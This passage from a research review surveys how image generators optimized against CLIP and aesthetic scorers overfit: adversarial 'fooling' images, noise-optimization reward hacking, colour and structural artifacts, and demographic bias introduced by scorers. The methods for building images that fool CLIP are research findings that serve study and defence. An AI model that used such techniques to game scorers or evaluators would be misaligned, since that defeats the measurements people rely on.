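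*PreviewDiff* (2026) uses a general model as a critic, which inspects early previews and suggests changes to the prompt. People preferred its results to those of EvoSearch and best-of-n, again with larger gains in content than in style. In *ProxySearch* (2026), twenty lab volunteers read a prompt together with a named look, such as "dark and moody", and chose the image found by search about 72 per cent of the time in one part of the study and 84 per cent in another. Those are large effects, but judges can agree more easily on which image fits a named look than on which one they like better.

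*Z-Reward* (2026) has the clearest comparison with an unoptimized generator. It used a learned reward to update the generator's weights rather than guide a search. In blind comparisons on 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred the optimized generator's images. The reward covers realism, physical plausibility and match to the prompt as well as aesthetics, so any of these could explain the overall preference.

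The most similar modern experiment to Hall and Yaman's uses a general-purpose model instead of a taste predictor. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini select among 16 three-dimensional forms for 200 generations. Gemini tended to pick the images that came first in a long list, so the team gave it pairs and asked which form looked more like a target, such as a chicken or a diatom (a microscopic alga with a glassy shell). The eight winners went on to the next generation, along with one mutated copy of each.

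Several test runs got stuck. When the target was a diatom, Gemini kept choosing spiky, high-contrast forms like sea urchins, which had the right symmetry but not the delicate porous surface. In other runs it settled on tight spirals that could not develop legs or a head. Runs got stuck even though the program tried to add variety by deciding two of the eight contests on visual complexity alone every twenty generations. A complex starting form that had produced great variety when people made the selections was also limiting when Gemini made them.

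Banarse and colleagues consider the featured diatom run a success because it moved away from sea urchin shapes after about 90 generations and ended with a porous, glassy form. Much of their account comes from Gemini's summaries of its choices, and they did not ask outside judges to compare the final forms with ones bred by hand.

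## What goes wrong when CLIP steers image generation?

A search for pictures that match a text can fail in the same way as a search for attractive ones, and the failure is easier to spot, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat. The scorer in most of this work is CLIP. If c is its vector for a text and e its vector for an image, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

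CLIP score = (c · e) / (|c| × |e|).

The CLIP score could in theory reach 1, but even a photograph and a well-fitting caption usually score only about 0.3. A generator G turns a latent code z into an image G(z). To make a picture from a text, a program can search for the z that gives G(z) and the text the highest CLIP score, without training CLIP or G any further.

Ryan Murdock's BigSleep (2021) did this with BigGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of object. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe a similar system built on VQGAN, which assembles pictures from a learned set of image parts. Their code had been public since April 2021, and by their count people had used it more than 10 million times through commercial websites alone.

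### A higher score for the same picture

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) showed in *FuseDream* how easily such a search can go wrong. Their first demonstration used no generator and directly changed the pixels of an ordinary picture. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the picture's CLIP score for a text, then moved all the pixels slightly in those directions. The new picture looked identical to the old one but scored much higher. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, an input that a network gets wrong because of details that people ignore or cannot see.

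The second demonstration used BigGAN, so the search could only produce pictures the generator could make. The text was "A photo of a cat", and the starting code produced a dog. Gradient ascent raised the CLIP score, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog. Restricting a search to a generator's output is therefore not enough to prevent adversarial examples.

Liu and colleagues' repair, which they call AugCLIP, is to score many altered copies of each image instead of the image itself:

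AugCLIP score = average CLIP score of random alterations of the image.

The alterations shift the picture, resize it, change its colours or blank out a patch. When the search used this average, the dog soon became a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose about as much as it had in the failed search, so it would have been no help in telling the cat from the altered dog that the failed search produced. Raising the plain score, however, did little to raise the average.

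Averaging CLIP's score over altered copies of a picture helps because an adversarial pattern usually depends on the exact arrangement of pixels. A change that fools CLIP in one position may do nothing once the picture has shifted slightly, and it has to work on most of the copies to raise the average. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a shift or a change of colour, and CLIP saw varied views and colours in training, so averaging does little harm to the scores of pictures that match the prompt.

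*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that averaging a bounded score over random noise limits how steeply it can change, even if the original score jumps abruptly between nearly identical images. A tiny change to the image can then raise the averaged score only slightly. The proof concerns added noise, but an experiment with ten kinds of alteration, including shifts and colour changes, suggested a similar benefit. *NatADiff* (2025), which makes natural-looking images to fool classifiers, also uses such alterations to steer the search towards visible features, though this slightly lowers image quality.

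### Checking CLIP with another scorer

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a scorer could pick out each generated picture's own caption from among 100. They generated the pictures from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They ran the test once with CLIP as the scorer and once with an older image-and-text model whose score BigSleep and FuseDream had never optimized.

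| Pictures | CLIP picks the right caption (%) | Older model picks the right caption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| BigSleep, optimized on CLIP | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| FuseDream, four versions, optimized on AugCLIP | 96.4–98.5 | 63.7–66.1 |
| DM-GAN, trained using the older model | 65.5 | 91.9 |

When scored by CLIP, BigSleep's pictures match their captions better than real photographs do, but they do far worse when scored by the older model. DM-GAN, an earlier text-to-image generator, shows the opposite pattern because it was trained to score well on the older model. Each generator beat real photographs only on the model it had been optimized for, so a score above that of real photographs is a reason for suspicion.

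FuseDream's images score close to real photographs on the older, held-out model, but the averaging may not explain all of that result, because FuseDream also starts by scoring 10,000 random codes, keeps a handful of the best, and searches over blends of them. The held-out model's score is only a proxy for human judgment, and Liu and colleagues did not report human ratings.

### CLIP guidance and human judges

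Because a diffusion model works in many small steps, CLIP can influence the picture at each one. Given a noisy picture x, the model predicts an average μ and a spread Σ for the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. CLIP guidance shifts that average:

new μ = μ + s × Σ × ∇(e(x) · c).

Here e(x) is CLIP's vector for the noisy picture, c is the text vector, and ∇ is the gradient, the change in pixels that would most quickly improve the match between e(x) and c. The guidance scale s sets how strongly CLIP influences the picture. At s = 0, the model generates as usual.

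In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested this on a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters. The public versions of CLIP had learned from clean pictures and might score half-finished ones badly, so the team trained its own version on noisy pictures. They compared the results with classifier-free guidance, a method that uses no outside scorer. For this, they replaced a fifth of the captions with blank text during a further round of training, so that the model learned to work with and without a caption. When generating, it predicts the noise ε in the picture both ways and exaggerates the difference:

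new ε = ε(blank) + s × (ε(caption) − ε(blank)).

At s = 1 this is the model's ordinary prediction for the caption. Larger values push the picture further towards whatever the caption changes.

When Nichol and colleagues increased the guidance scale for each method, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Classifier-free guidance was generally as good or better on automatic measures of realism and variety. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation, so they asked people to judge the images.

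They first used human comparisons to find the best scale for each method, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. Judges then chose which of two pictures was more photorealistic, or which better matched a caption. A tie counted as half a win for each side. They used 1,000 comparisons for each question to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from their game results.

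| Method | Elo, match to caption | Elo, photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). By that formula, classifier-free guidance should beat CLIP guidance about 71 per cent of the time on photorealism and 62 per cent on matching the caption. CLIP guidance should beat no guidance 69 per cent of the time on matching the caption but only 52 per cent on photorealism.

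CLIP guidance therefore made the pictures more relevant, but compared with the competing method, it helped less than the CLIP score implied. This looks like score inflation, but it is not evidence of overoptimization, because the final comparison used the scale people had liked best and so could not show a decline at higher scales.

A smaller, public version of CLIP evaluated the pictures, and the model that had guided them had learned partly from the same data. Using a separate evaluator did not prevent the wrong ranking. The two face detectors in Correia and colleagues' experiment likewise shared most of their weaknesses. The human results fit the suspicion of adversarial examples but do not prove it, because CLIP might also have ranked the methods wrongly by giving too much weight to a visible feature that people care less about.

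Crowson and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested the smaller GLIDE model that OpenAI released publicly. Raters used a scale of 1 to 5 to score how well images for twelve prompts matched the text. CLIP guidance averaged 3.3 and classifier-free guidance 2.3, and classifier-free guidance did not score higher on any prompt. The released model was trained on data filtered to exclude people, and many of the prompts asked for artistic styles. Classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator has already learned, so a weaker generator may gain more from CLIP's broader training. That explanation is tentative because the test used so few prompts, all chosen by the researchers.

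Their own system, VQGAN-CLIP, averaged 4.6 in the same test, although it runs 400 steps of gradient ascent on the image's similarity to the text. Like AugCLIP, it averages the similarity over many randomly cropped and altered copies of the image. It also penalises large values in the latent code. Without the penalty, patches of unwanted texture often remained. With enough safeguards, a search on CLIP can evidently produce pictures that people think match the text.

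### What replaced CLIP guidance

Classifier-free guidance became the standard method anyway. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the image generators that adopted it. *P-Guide* (2026) calls it the dominant technique and adds the more recent Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Its drawback is that it runs the network twice at every step.

Ho and Salimans, who invented classifier-free guidance, argue in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that it cannot be a gradient-based attack on a classifier, because its steps do not follow any classifier's gradient. That removes one route to adversarial examples, but *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that large guidance scales can still exaggerate colours and artifacts. Several newer versions adjust the formula to avoid this. According to *Guidance Matters* (2026),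 one of them, APG, eliminates the excessive colour at large scales.

### One picture for many texts

CLIP is still widely used to search image collections and score pictures, so its errors matter beyond guiding image generation. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that score highly for many unrelated texts. For the texts, they used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". They maximized the lowest of an image's ten scores, so that it could not succeed by matching only a few of the texts very well.

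The experiments used three search methods. The first started from random pixels and took 1,000 gradient steps. The second also followed gradients, but it started from an existing picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The third was an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, which used only the scores. It varied a latent code of 7,056 numbers, which a network taken from Stable Diffusion decoded into an image.

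They then repeated the searches for 25 randomly chosen categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last two columns of the table give the share of photographs that the new images outscored on the photographs' own labels.

| Image | CLIP scores for the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted categories (%) | Photographs outscored, 975 other categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
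| Each real painting, with its own title | 0.27–0.33 | – | – |
| Gradient search from random pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9 | 87.3 |
| Gradient search from an existing picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8 | 88.6 |
| Evolution of a latent code | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9 | 74.0 |

The image from random pixels looks much like noise, and the evolved one is an unrecognisable, grainy pattern. The altered picture still resembles the original but has visible artifacts. All three also scored well on categories the search had not targeted, partly because many ImageNet categories are related. For example, images aimed at some kinds of dog scored almost as highly for other kinds.

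Freiberger and colleagues trace the problem to a gap between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors. Even after training, the two groups lie in different regions, which is why good matches score far below 1. The vector of an unnatural image can lie outside the region of ordinary images and be closer to many texts at once.

To test this, they moved the two groups of vectors a quarter of the way towards each other along the line between their averages. The existing fooling images then outscored only 1 to 3 per cent of the photographs in the targeted categories. New images made against the adjusted model still outscored 39 to 63 per cent of those photographs, so the gap seems to explain a good part of the weakness but not all.

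They also tried retraining CLIP to assign fooling images to a special label. This lowered the old image's score, but a new search found another image that scored about as well as real photographs. The same thing happened in many of the retraining rounds in evolutionary art. BLIP and SigLIP, newer models that link images and text, were also vulnerable. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP, discussed later, are another possible remedy.

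Blurring any part of the fooling image made for the painting titles lowered its score by 0.1 to 0.2, while real paintings were less sensitive. This supports the idea behind AugCLIP, since cropping or covering part of such an image should also lower its score. However, Freiberger and colleagues did not search on an averaged score, so a thorough search might still find fooling images that score highly after these alterations.

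### Drawing with strokes and triangles

A different safeguard is to limit what the program can draw. A search that only places brushstrokes has to build its picture from larger shapes, so it can't add arbitrary fine patterns the way a search over pixels can. In *CLIPDraw*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) used gradient ascent to adjust the position, thickness and colour of 256 curved strokes, averaging the CLIP score over eight cropped and tilted copies of the drawing.

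Frans and colleagues compared this with versions that each lacked one safeguard. When they kept the strokes but scored only the unaltered drawing, the results scored highly but made no sense to people. When they kept the averaging but searched over pixels, they got interesting textures without coherent shapes or colours. Only the version with both safeguards reliably produced recognisable drawings. They judged the results by eye, but the contrast suggests that restricting a search to strokes still leaves it many ways to exploit CLIP.

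Some of the drawings matched their texts in unintended ways. A drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" contained letters resembling "Yeti", and one for "Fast Food" had hamburgers and two joggers in a race. These results come from optimizing only for relevance to the text. They are not adversarial examples, because a viewer can see how each drawing relates to its text.

Frans and colleagues could discourage lettering in drawings by penalising similarity to the phrase "words and text". They found no phrase that worked the same way against ugliness, and penalising similarity to "a low-quality drawing" did not consistently help. They note that a drawing can match its prompt closely according to CLIP and still look messy and ugly.

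In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021) used evolution to create pictures made of brushstrokes. Each candidate was a set of small neural networks and their input numbers, which together produced a series of strokes. The program picked two candidates, scored how well their pictures matched a text, and replaced the loser with a mutated copy of the winner, repeating this 100,000 times per run. The scorer was usually a model of the same design as CLIP, trained on 1.8 billion captioned images.

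The team tried several other ways of drawing, and evolving individual pixels worked worst. Although the search used no gradients, it produced what they call "extremely adversarial examples", which scored high but did not resemble what the text described. They reduced the problem by randomly tilting and stretching each picture before scoring it, and then did this for every kind of drawing.

Another reason for the change was a run for the word "scream". The picture quickly came to resemble a scream, but as evolution continued and the score kept rising, it became abstract and the resemblance faded. This fits the definition of overoptimization, and it is one of the few cases in this work where someone observed the decline. However, it was a single run, and only the researchers judged it.

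The scorer could also reward odd details in successful pictures. Fernando and colleagues removed marks one at a time from a drawing of an apple and found that most of the marks important to the score made up its stem or red top. But two purple marks to the left, with no obvious connection to an apple, also contributed strongly.

Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, restricted the drawing much further. Their pictures typically consist of 50 transparent triangles, each with ten adjustable numbers for its corners, colour and opacity, so the search varies only 500 numbers. They too averaged the score over random crops to prevent overfitting. After 2,000 steps, the pictures were abstract but recognisably related to texts such as "Human" or "Walt Disney Land". Using 200 triangles improved the picture for a description of Google's headquarters but gave a poor one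 for "A picture of Tokyo", perhaps because too many triangles covered one another.

### Does a search without gradients find fewer adversarial images?

Gradient ascent can raise the score by combining thousands of image changes too small for people to notice. Evolutionary search would plausibly have more trouble coordinating such changes because it uses only total scores.

Evolutionary search can produce adversarial images without gradients. This happened both when Fernando and colleagues evolved pixels and when Freiberger and colleagues evolved a latent code. The latent code search was much less efficient than gradient search. For the painting titles, it tried about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or about 558,000 images, and still scored well below what gradient methods achieved in 1,000 steps. The gradient methods changed pixels, and Freiberger and colleagues think that both the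 lack of gradients and the restriction to a latent space held the evolutionary search back.

Tian and Ha compared gradients and evolution more closely by using each to arrange 200 triangles under the same CLIP score. Both methods produced pictures that fitted the text, but Tian and Ha thought the evolved pictures had clearer shapes and boundaries. When the target was a specific picture rather than a text, the gradient method tended to add textures that the target did not have, while evolution reached a slightly higher score. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of gradients, because random crops protected both methods and the evolutionary algorithm itself estimates a gradient by testing random variations. Tian and Ha regard the general comparison as an open problem.

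Liu and colleagues also tried a gradient-free optimizer on the AugCLIP score. After about five minutes, it had failed to make realistic pictures of a pineapple or a motorbike helmet, which FuseDream managed in a similar time. Given half an hour, it could produce pictures related to the text. The gradient-free optimizer was therefore slower, but it may not be less prone to overoptimization. Testing that would mean giving both kinds of search the same generator and scorer, stopping them at the same score, and asking outside judges to compare the pictures, which none of these teams did.

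## What happens to images as their aesthetic score is pushed up?

A CLIP score roughly measures how well an image matches a text, but the LAION predictor takes only the image as input, so a search can raise the aesthetic score by changing what the image shows. Most experiments on this use diffusion models. The simplest search adjusts the random noise from which the model starts, one image at a time.

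### How a search changes the noise

Call the starting noise z and the finished image M(z). If the model adds no further randomness while it removes the noise, z alone determines the picture. A search can then leave the model's weights as they are and look for the noise whose picture has the highest score r:

maximise r(M(z)).

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, call this method DNO. Each round generates the image, scores it, and takes one step of gradient ascent on z:

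new z = z + ℓ × ∇r(M(z)).

Here ∇ is the gradient and ℓ sets the size of the step. Some diffusion models add fresh noise at every stage of generation, and for those DNO adjusts the later noise as well.

To find the gradient, the computer must work backwards through every denoising step. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues estimate in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* that storing all the intermediate results for 50 steps would take nearly a terabyte of memory. Their method, DOODL, makes each denoising step reversible, so the computer can reconstruct those results instead of storing them. One round takes about 45 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, and a typical run has 10 to 50 rounds. Several later teams use generators that need only one denoising step, so the search takes much less computation.

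Tang and colleagues prove that the average score rises with every round if the steps are small enough. Let L be a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change. The gain per round is then at least

(ℓ − ℓ²L/2) × (average squared length of the gradient),

which is positive whenever ℓ is below 2/L and the gradient has not vanished. The theorem covers the score alone and promises nothing about the pictures. Tang and colleagues found that the search sometimes reached images with high scores that the original model would hardly ever have produced, and they call this out-of-distribution reward hacking.

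Such images appear because the model has learned to denoise only noise whose values average zero, have squares that average one, and form no pattern. Gradient steps can disturb all three properties. DOODL rescales the noise to its original length after each round, but this restores only the average square. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) shows that noise with the right spread of values can still contain a regular pattern, which visibly damages the image. Keeping the noise close to its starting values does not guarantee a similar image either. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which a tiny change to the noise produces a very different picture.

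### The score rises and the other judges' scores fall

Hwang and colleagues generated images of animals with a one-step version of FLUX, a recent image generator, and took 500 gradient steps to raise the LAION score. Every 100 steps, they also scored the images with ImageReward and HPSv2, which the search did not use. The table shows the run in which nothing constrained the noise.

| Gradient steps | LAION aesthetic score (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) |
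|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.2958 |
| 100 | 6.39 | 0.399 | 0.2726 |
| 200 | 7.02 | 0.408 | 0.2679 |
| 300 | 7.42 | 0.342 | 0.2645 |
| 400 | 7.82 | 0.351 | 0.2639 |
| 500 | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.2641 |

If the two held-out models, ImageReward and HPSv2, approximate human judgment well, this is overoptimization. Hwang and colleagues describe the decline as steady, but 89 per cent of the total fall in ImageReward and 73 per cent of that in HPSv2 came in the first 100 steps, when the aesthetic score had made less than a fifth of its gain. The aesthetic score then rose by another 1.7 points while the held-out scores barely moved. Perhaps the early steps did most of the damage, or perhaps ImageReward and HPSv2 are insensitive to what went wrong later. The pictures may also have improved briefly before the first measurement.

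The damage is easier to judge on ImageReward's scale than on HPSv2's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 0.48 means people would choose the starting picture over the final one about 62 per cent of the time. That is a clear preference, but it does not suggest that the pictures had become unrecognisable. Hwang and colleagues describe the visible result as cartoon-like artifacts.

A high aesthetic score did not always come with this much damage. Hwang and colleagues repeated the search with a constraint on the length of the noise, taken from *ReNO* (2024), another noise optimization method. The constrained search reached an aesthetic score of 8.15, slightly above the unconstrained run, but its ImageReward score was 0.775 instead of 0.346. Two searches can therefore raise the proxy score by similar amounts but affect the images very differently, so the gain in proxy score is an unreliable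 measure of optimization pressure.

The choice of scorer mattered too. In a second experiment, with 60 prompts about shapes, textures and arrangements of objects, Hwang and colleagues optimized PickScore instead. Even without a constraint, ImageReward rose from 0.483 to 0.520 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288. PickScore takes the prompt into account, so a search cannot raise it as easily by moving away from the prompt's subject. But the experiments also used different prompts and step sizes, so the scorer may not explain the whole difference.

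Scores above 7 are unusual among existing pictures. The audit by Taylor and colleagues covers about 1.2 billion web images that scored at least 4.5, and only about 625,000 of them reached 6.5. Among 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, two reached 7. The unconstrained search passed 7 within 200 steps on average, so it soon depended on the predictor's accuracy in a range with few pictures to check it against.

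### What people thought of the results

Wallace and colleagues tested DOODL on existing photographs. They converted each photo into the noise that would generate it, then adjusted the noise to bring the aesthetic score closer to 10. Five people looked at each of 96 edited photos and judged whether it had both kept its content and become more appealing, so an attractive picture of something else counted as a failure. DOODL's edits passed significantly more often than those of an older guidance method. But the test covered only finished edits, and DOODL made them with several safeguards, including limits on the gradient and an average over 16 crops of each image.

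In the *ReNO* study, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers preferred optimized images from SD-Turbo, a fast one-step generator, to its ordinary output up to 77 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that noise optimization can improve images. However, ReNO's reward models take the prompt as input, so the result is more comparable to Hwang and colleagues' PickScore experiment than to their search on the aesthetic score.

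Zhai and colleagues provide the best evidence from human judgments that pushing up the score harms images. They ran 50 rounds of search to raise the LAION aesthetic score of images from an older version of Stable Diffusion. In one example, the search method DNO produced a high-scoring image without the fly specified in the prompt. Their own method, MIRA, penalizes moving away from the images the model would normally produce. Its images had lower aesthetic scores than DNO's, but 100 participants preferred them in 80.3 per cent of comparisons.

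People in that comparison strongly favoured the pictures with the lower scores. This doesn't show that DNO made the images worse than they were at the start, because the participants never saw the starting images. Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to compare the optimized images with the unoptimized ones. GPT-4o chose DNO's images over the unoptimized ones less often than it chose MIRA's, although DNO's had higher scores. But GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, because its instructions asked it to consider how far an image maximised the reward as well as its realism and fit to the prompt.

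When Zhai and colleagues switched to a larger generator and optimized HPSv2, people preferred MIRA to DNO only 55.75 per cent of the time. The gap may have been smaller because a stronger generator is harder to push into producing bad images, or because HPSv2, unlike the LAION predictor, takes the prompt into account.

None of these teams asked people to rate pictures from successive stages of a search on the LAION score. All the curves that show a decline during the search come from other models.

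### Recurring artifacts

The most common fault is excessive colour. Zhai and colleagues saw DNO's images drift towards high contrast and heavy saturation, and Hong and colleagues saw vivid backgrounds and unnatural colours when they trained a generator on HPS. Ordinary photographs with richer colour probably get higher ratings. But people seldom enter photos in contests with colours far past the natural range, so the ratings contain little evidence of where the benefit stops. The LAION predictor also can't represent a simple turning point, because it is linear in the image's CLIP vector. A feature that raises the score keeps raising it however strong the feature becomes.

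Images can also lose their subject, as with the missing fly. The predictor has no access to the prompt and can score a landscape higher than an insect. Zhai and colleagues show a more extreme case of the same failure with a reward for darkness, where DNO turned a scene that should have contained a white cat almost completely black.

Images also lose fine detail. Zhai and colleagues report unnatural textures and lighting in DNO's images, while Hwang and colleagues found a flat, cartoon-like look. This is probably because the predictor works from CLIP's summary of the whole image. CLIP learned to produce that summary by matching pictures to captions, and a caption rarely depends on whether each hair in an animal's fur looks right.

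Some optimized generators repeat one style across many pictures. According to Hong and colleagues, Clark's team found that diffusion models trained on differentiable rewards sometimes lost variety and developed visual patterns specific to the reward. The scorers rate each image separately, so a thousand pictures in the same golden light can all receive high scores, although a person looking through them would soon tire of it.

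The faults people recognise most easily are structural. Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs, impossible tennis rackets, and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers penalise such errors, they collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. The table shows how often some of the scorers gave the clean image the higher score, with a tie counted as half a correct answer.

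| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match to prompt) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6 |

HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did worse, rating the flawed image higher in 118 of 202 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. A search that maximises the aesthetic score might therefore slightly favour structural errors rather than just let them through. However, the two images in a pair also differed in other ways. If the flawed images tended to be more colourful, their colour may have raised their scores, rather than their flaws.

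The training data plausibly explain the ranking. Most of the LAION predictor's training images were photographs, which would rarely show a dog with five legs. ImageReward learned from generated pictures, and its annotators had to rate each one's fidelity before ranking them. HPS also learned from generated pictures, so exposure to them is evidently not enough. MANIQA scores technical quality, and an extra limb can be perfectly sharp and well lit. This may explain its result, even though a technical-quality score had helped to improve malformed cats in Roziere and colleagues' experiments.

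### Retraining the generator

Similar faults appear when the search changes the generator's weights instead of the noise. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. They used four different rewards in separate runs: HPS, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt, a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

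In the HPS run, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the pictures became less likely to contain the right objects. Shortly after step 1,200, the measurements collapsed. The detector and the matching model had the opposite effect, leading the generator to make simple pictures with one prominent object while its HPS and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours remained too strong. Structural errors appeared in every run. Hong and colleagues also trained an artifact detector to use as an added penalty, and its score did not improve meaningfully under any of the existing rewards.

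Whether HPS training did harm overall depended on the generator. Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges how well a picture fits the prompt and how realistic and attractive it is.

| Generator | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller, trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
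| Larger, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger, trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

The smaller generator's images improved in attractiveness, realism and prompt fit, despite their garish colours. The larger generator's images became more attractive but less realistic, and fitted their prompts slightly less well. The smaller generator's images were poor enough at first that most changes that raised HPS also improved GPT-4o's assessment. The larger generator had less room for such easy improvement, and errors in the reward had more effect. The comparison covers only two generators, and no people judged these images.

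Other teams have retrained diffusion models to raise aesthetic scores directly. The early method DDPO uses reinforcement learning and treats each denoising step as a decision, whereas Clark's team used the aesthetic predictor's gradients. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that access to such gradients makes reward hacking more likely. Their own reinforcement learning runs also produced artifacts, which shows that hacking can occur without that access.

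*Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares several ways of training Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic score and evaluates them with other metrics held out from training. Its own method did well on these metrics while the aesthetic score stayed below 7, but they declined slightly after that. The paper attributes the decline to overoptimization, which it considers inevitable. The supplement to *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports reward hacking with a newer scorer, Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, so the problem is not limited to LAION's model.

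### Whose taste does the score contain?

Some apparent artifacts reflect the taste of the people who supplied the ratings. About 60 per cent of the images used to train the LAION predictor came from DPChallenge between 2002 and 2012. Another third came from AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87 per cent of that group's ratings. Schuhmann used his own taste to decide how to weight the sources.

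In Taylor and colleagues' study of museum collections, 177 of the 249,351 Metropolitan Museum images had an aesthetic score of 6.5 or more. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic collections. This may be partly because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, such as pots and armour, whatever their origin.

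A collection of mainly modern Western art avoids some of that problem. In it, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Dalí. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. A search that starts from an abstract picture can therefore raise the score a lot by making the picture realistic. Whether that improves the picture depends on whether the viewer wanted an abstract one.

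*Position* (2025), which argues against a universal standard of beauty, tested HPSv3 on photographs made to break the usual rules of attractiveness. Even when the prompt specified this kind of image, HPSv3 scored the photographs lower than clean, polished images that did not fit the prompt.

Such biases can also change the people in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) first looked for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman in response to "a photo of a doctor". They then used ReNO to optimize the noise on one scorer at a time. Among images that had not originally shown a White person, 89 per cent did after optimization with HPS, compared with 76 per cent with ImageReward and 36 per cent with CLIP. Images that began with a White person almost always kept one. When the search minimized the scores instead, the people mostly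 kept their original appearance.

Optimizing PickScore instead raised the share of sexualised images, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, in a test with prompts that stated each person's race and gender. The LAION score produced a similar gap between women and men with one of the three generators. The prompts did not ask for either change. A viewer who saw only the final picture might find it attractive and have no reason to suspect that the search had replaced the person in it.

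Audits of a scorer can mislead if they use the wrong kind of image. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of people and changed nothing else. The LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin on generated faces, and choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by about one level on a six-level medical scale. The shift disappeared on 210 real photographs, where faces close to their original state scored highest. Changing the brightness outside the skin by the same amount lowered the score about as much, so the predictor was probably responding to signs of editing and not to skin colour. The result for real faces is the better guide to what the predictor learned, but a search works on generated faces, so the higher scores for darker skin could still affect it.

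### Judges with the same weaknesses

The studies of noise optimization and retraining mostly use other models as held-out judges. The LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all depend on CLIP, so a picture that CLIP represents wrongly could receive an undeserved high score from all three. ImageReward, as Xu points out, is built on BLIP instead. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS while the content of the pictures got worse, so an experimenter who used the LAION predictor as the only held-out judge would have reported a success.

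HPSv2 is built on CLIP, but its score still fell in Hwang and colleagues' main experiment, so shared features did not hide the failure. HPSv2 also takes the prompt into account and learned from different ratings, and either difference could have been enough to reveal the problem. A fall in a related judge's score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because shared errors would tend to push the score up, while a rise is much weaker evidence of success. ImageReward's fall is therefore the more useful measurement of the two, although its training data may give it some of the same preferences.

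The race results also need checking, because Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to classify the people in the images, comparing each picture with portraits of volunteers who had stated their own race. HPS is a version of CLIP, so in principle a search could have raised the score and changed the classification without changing how the person looked. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the change was nearly as common with ImageReward, which does not use CLIP, and is clearly visible in the published examples.

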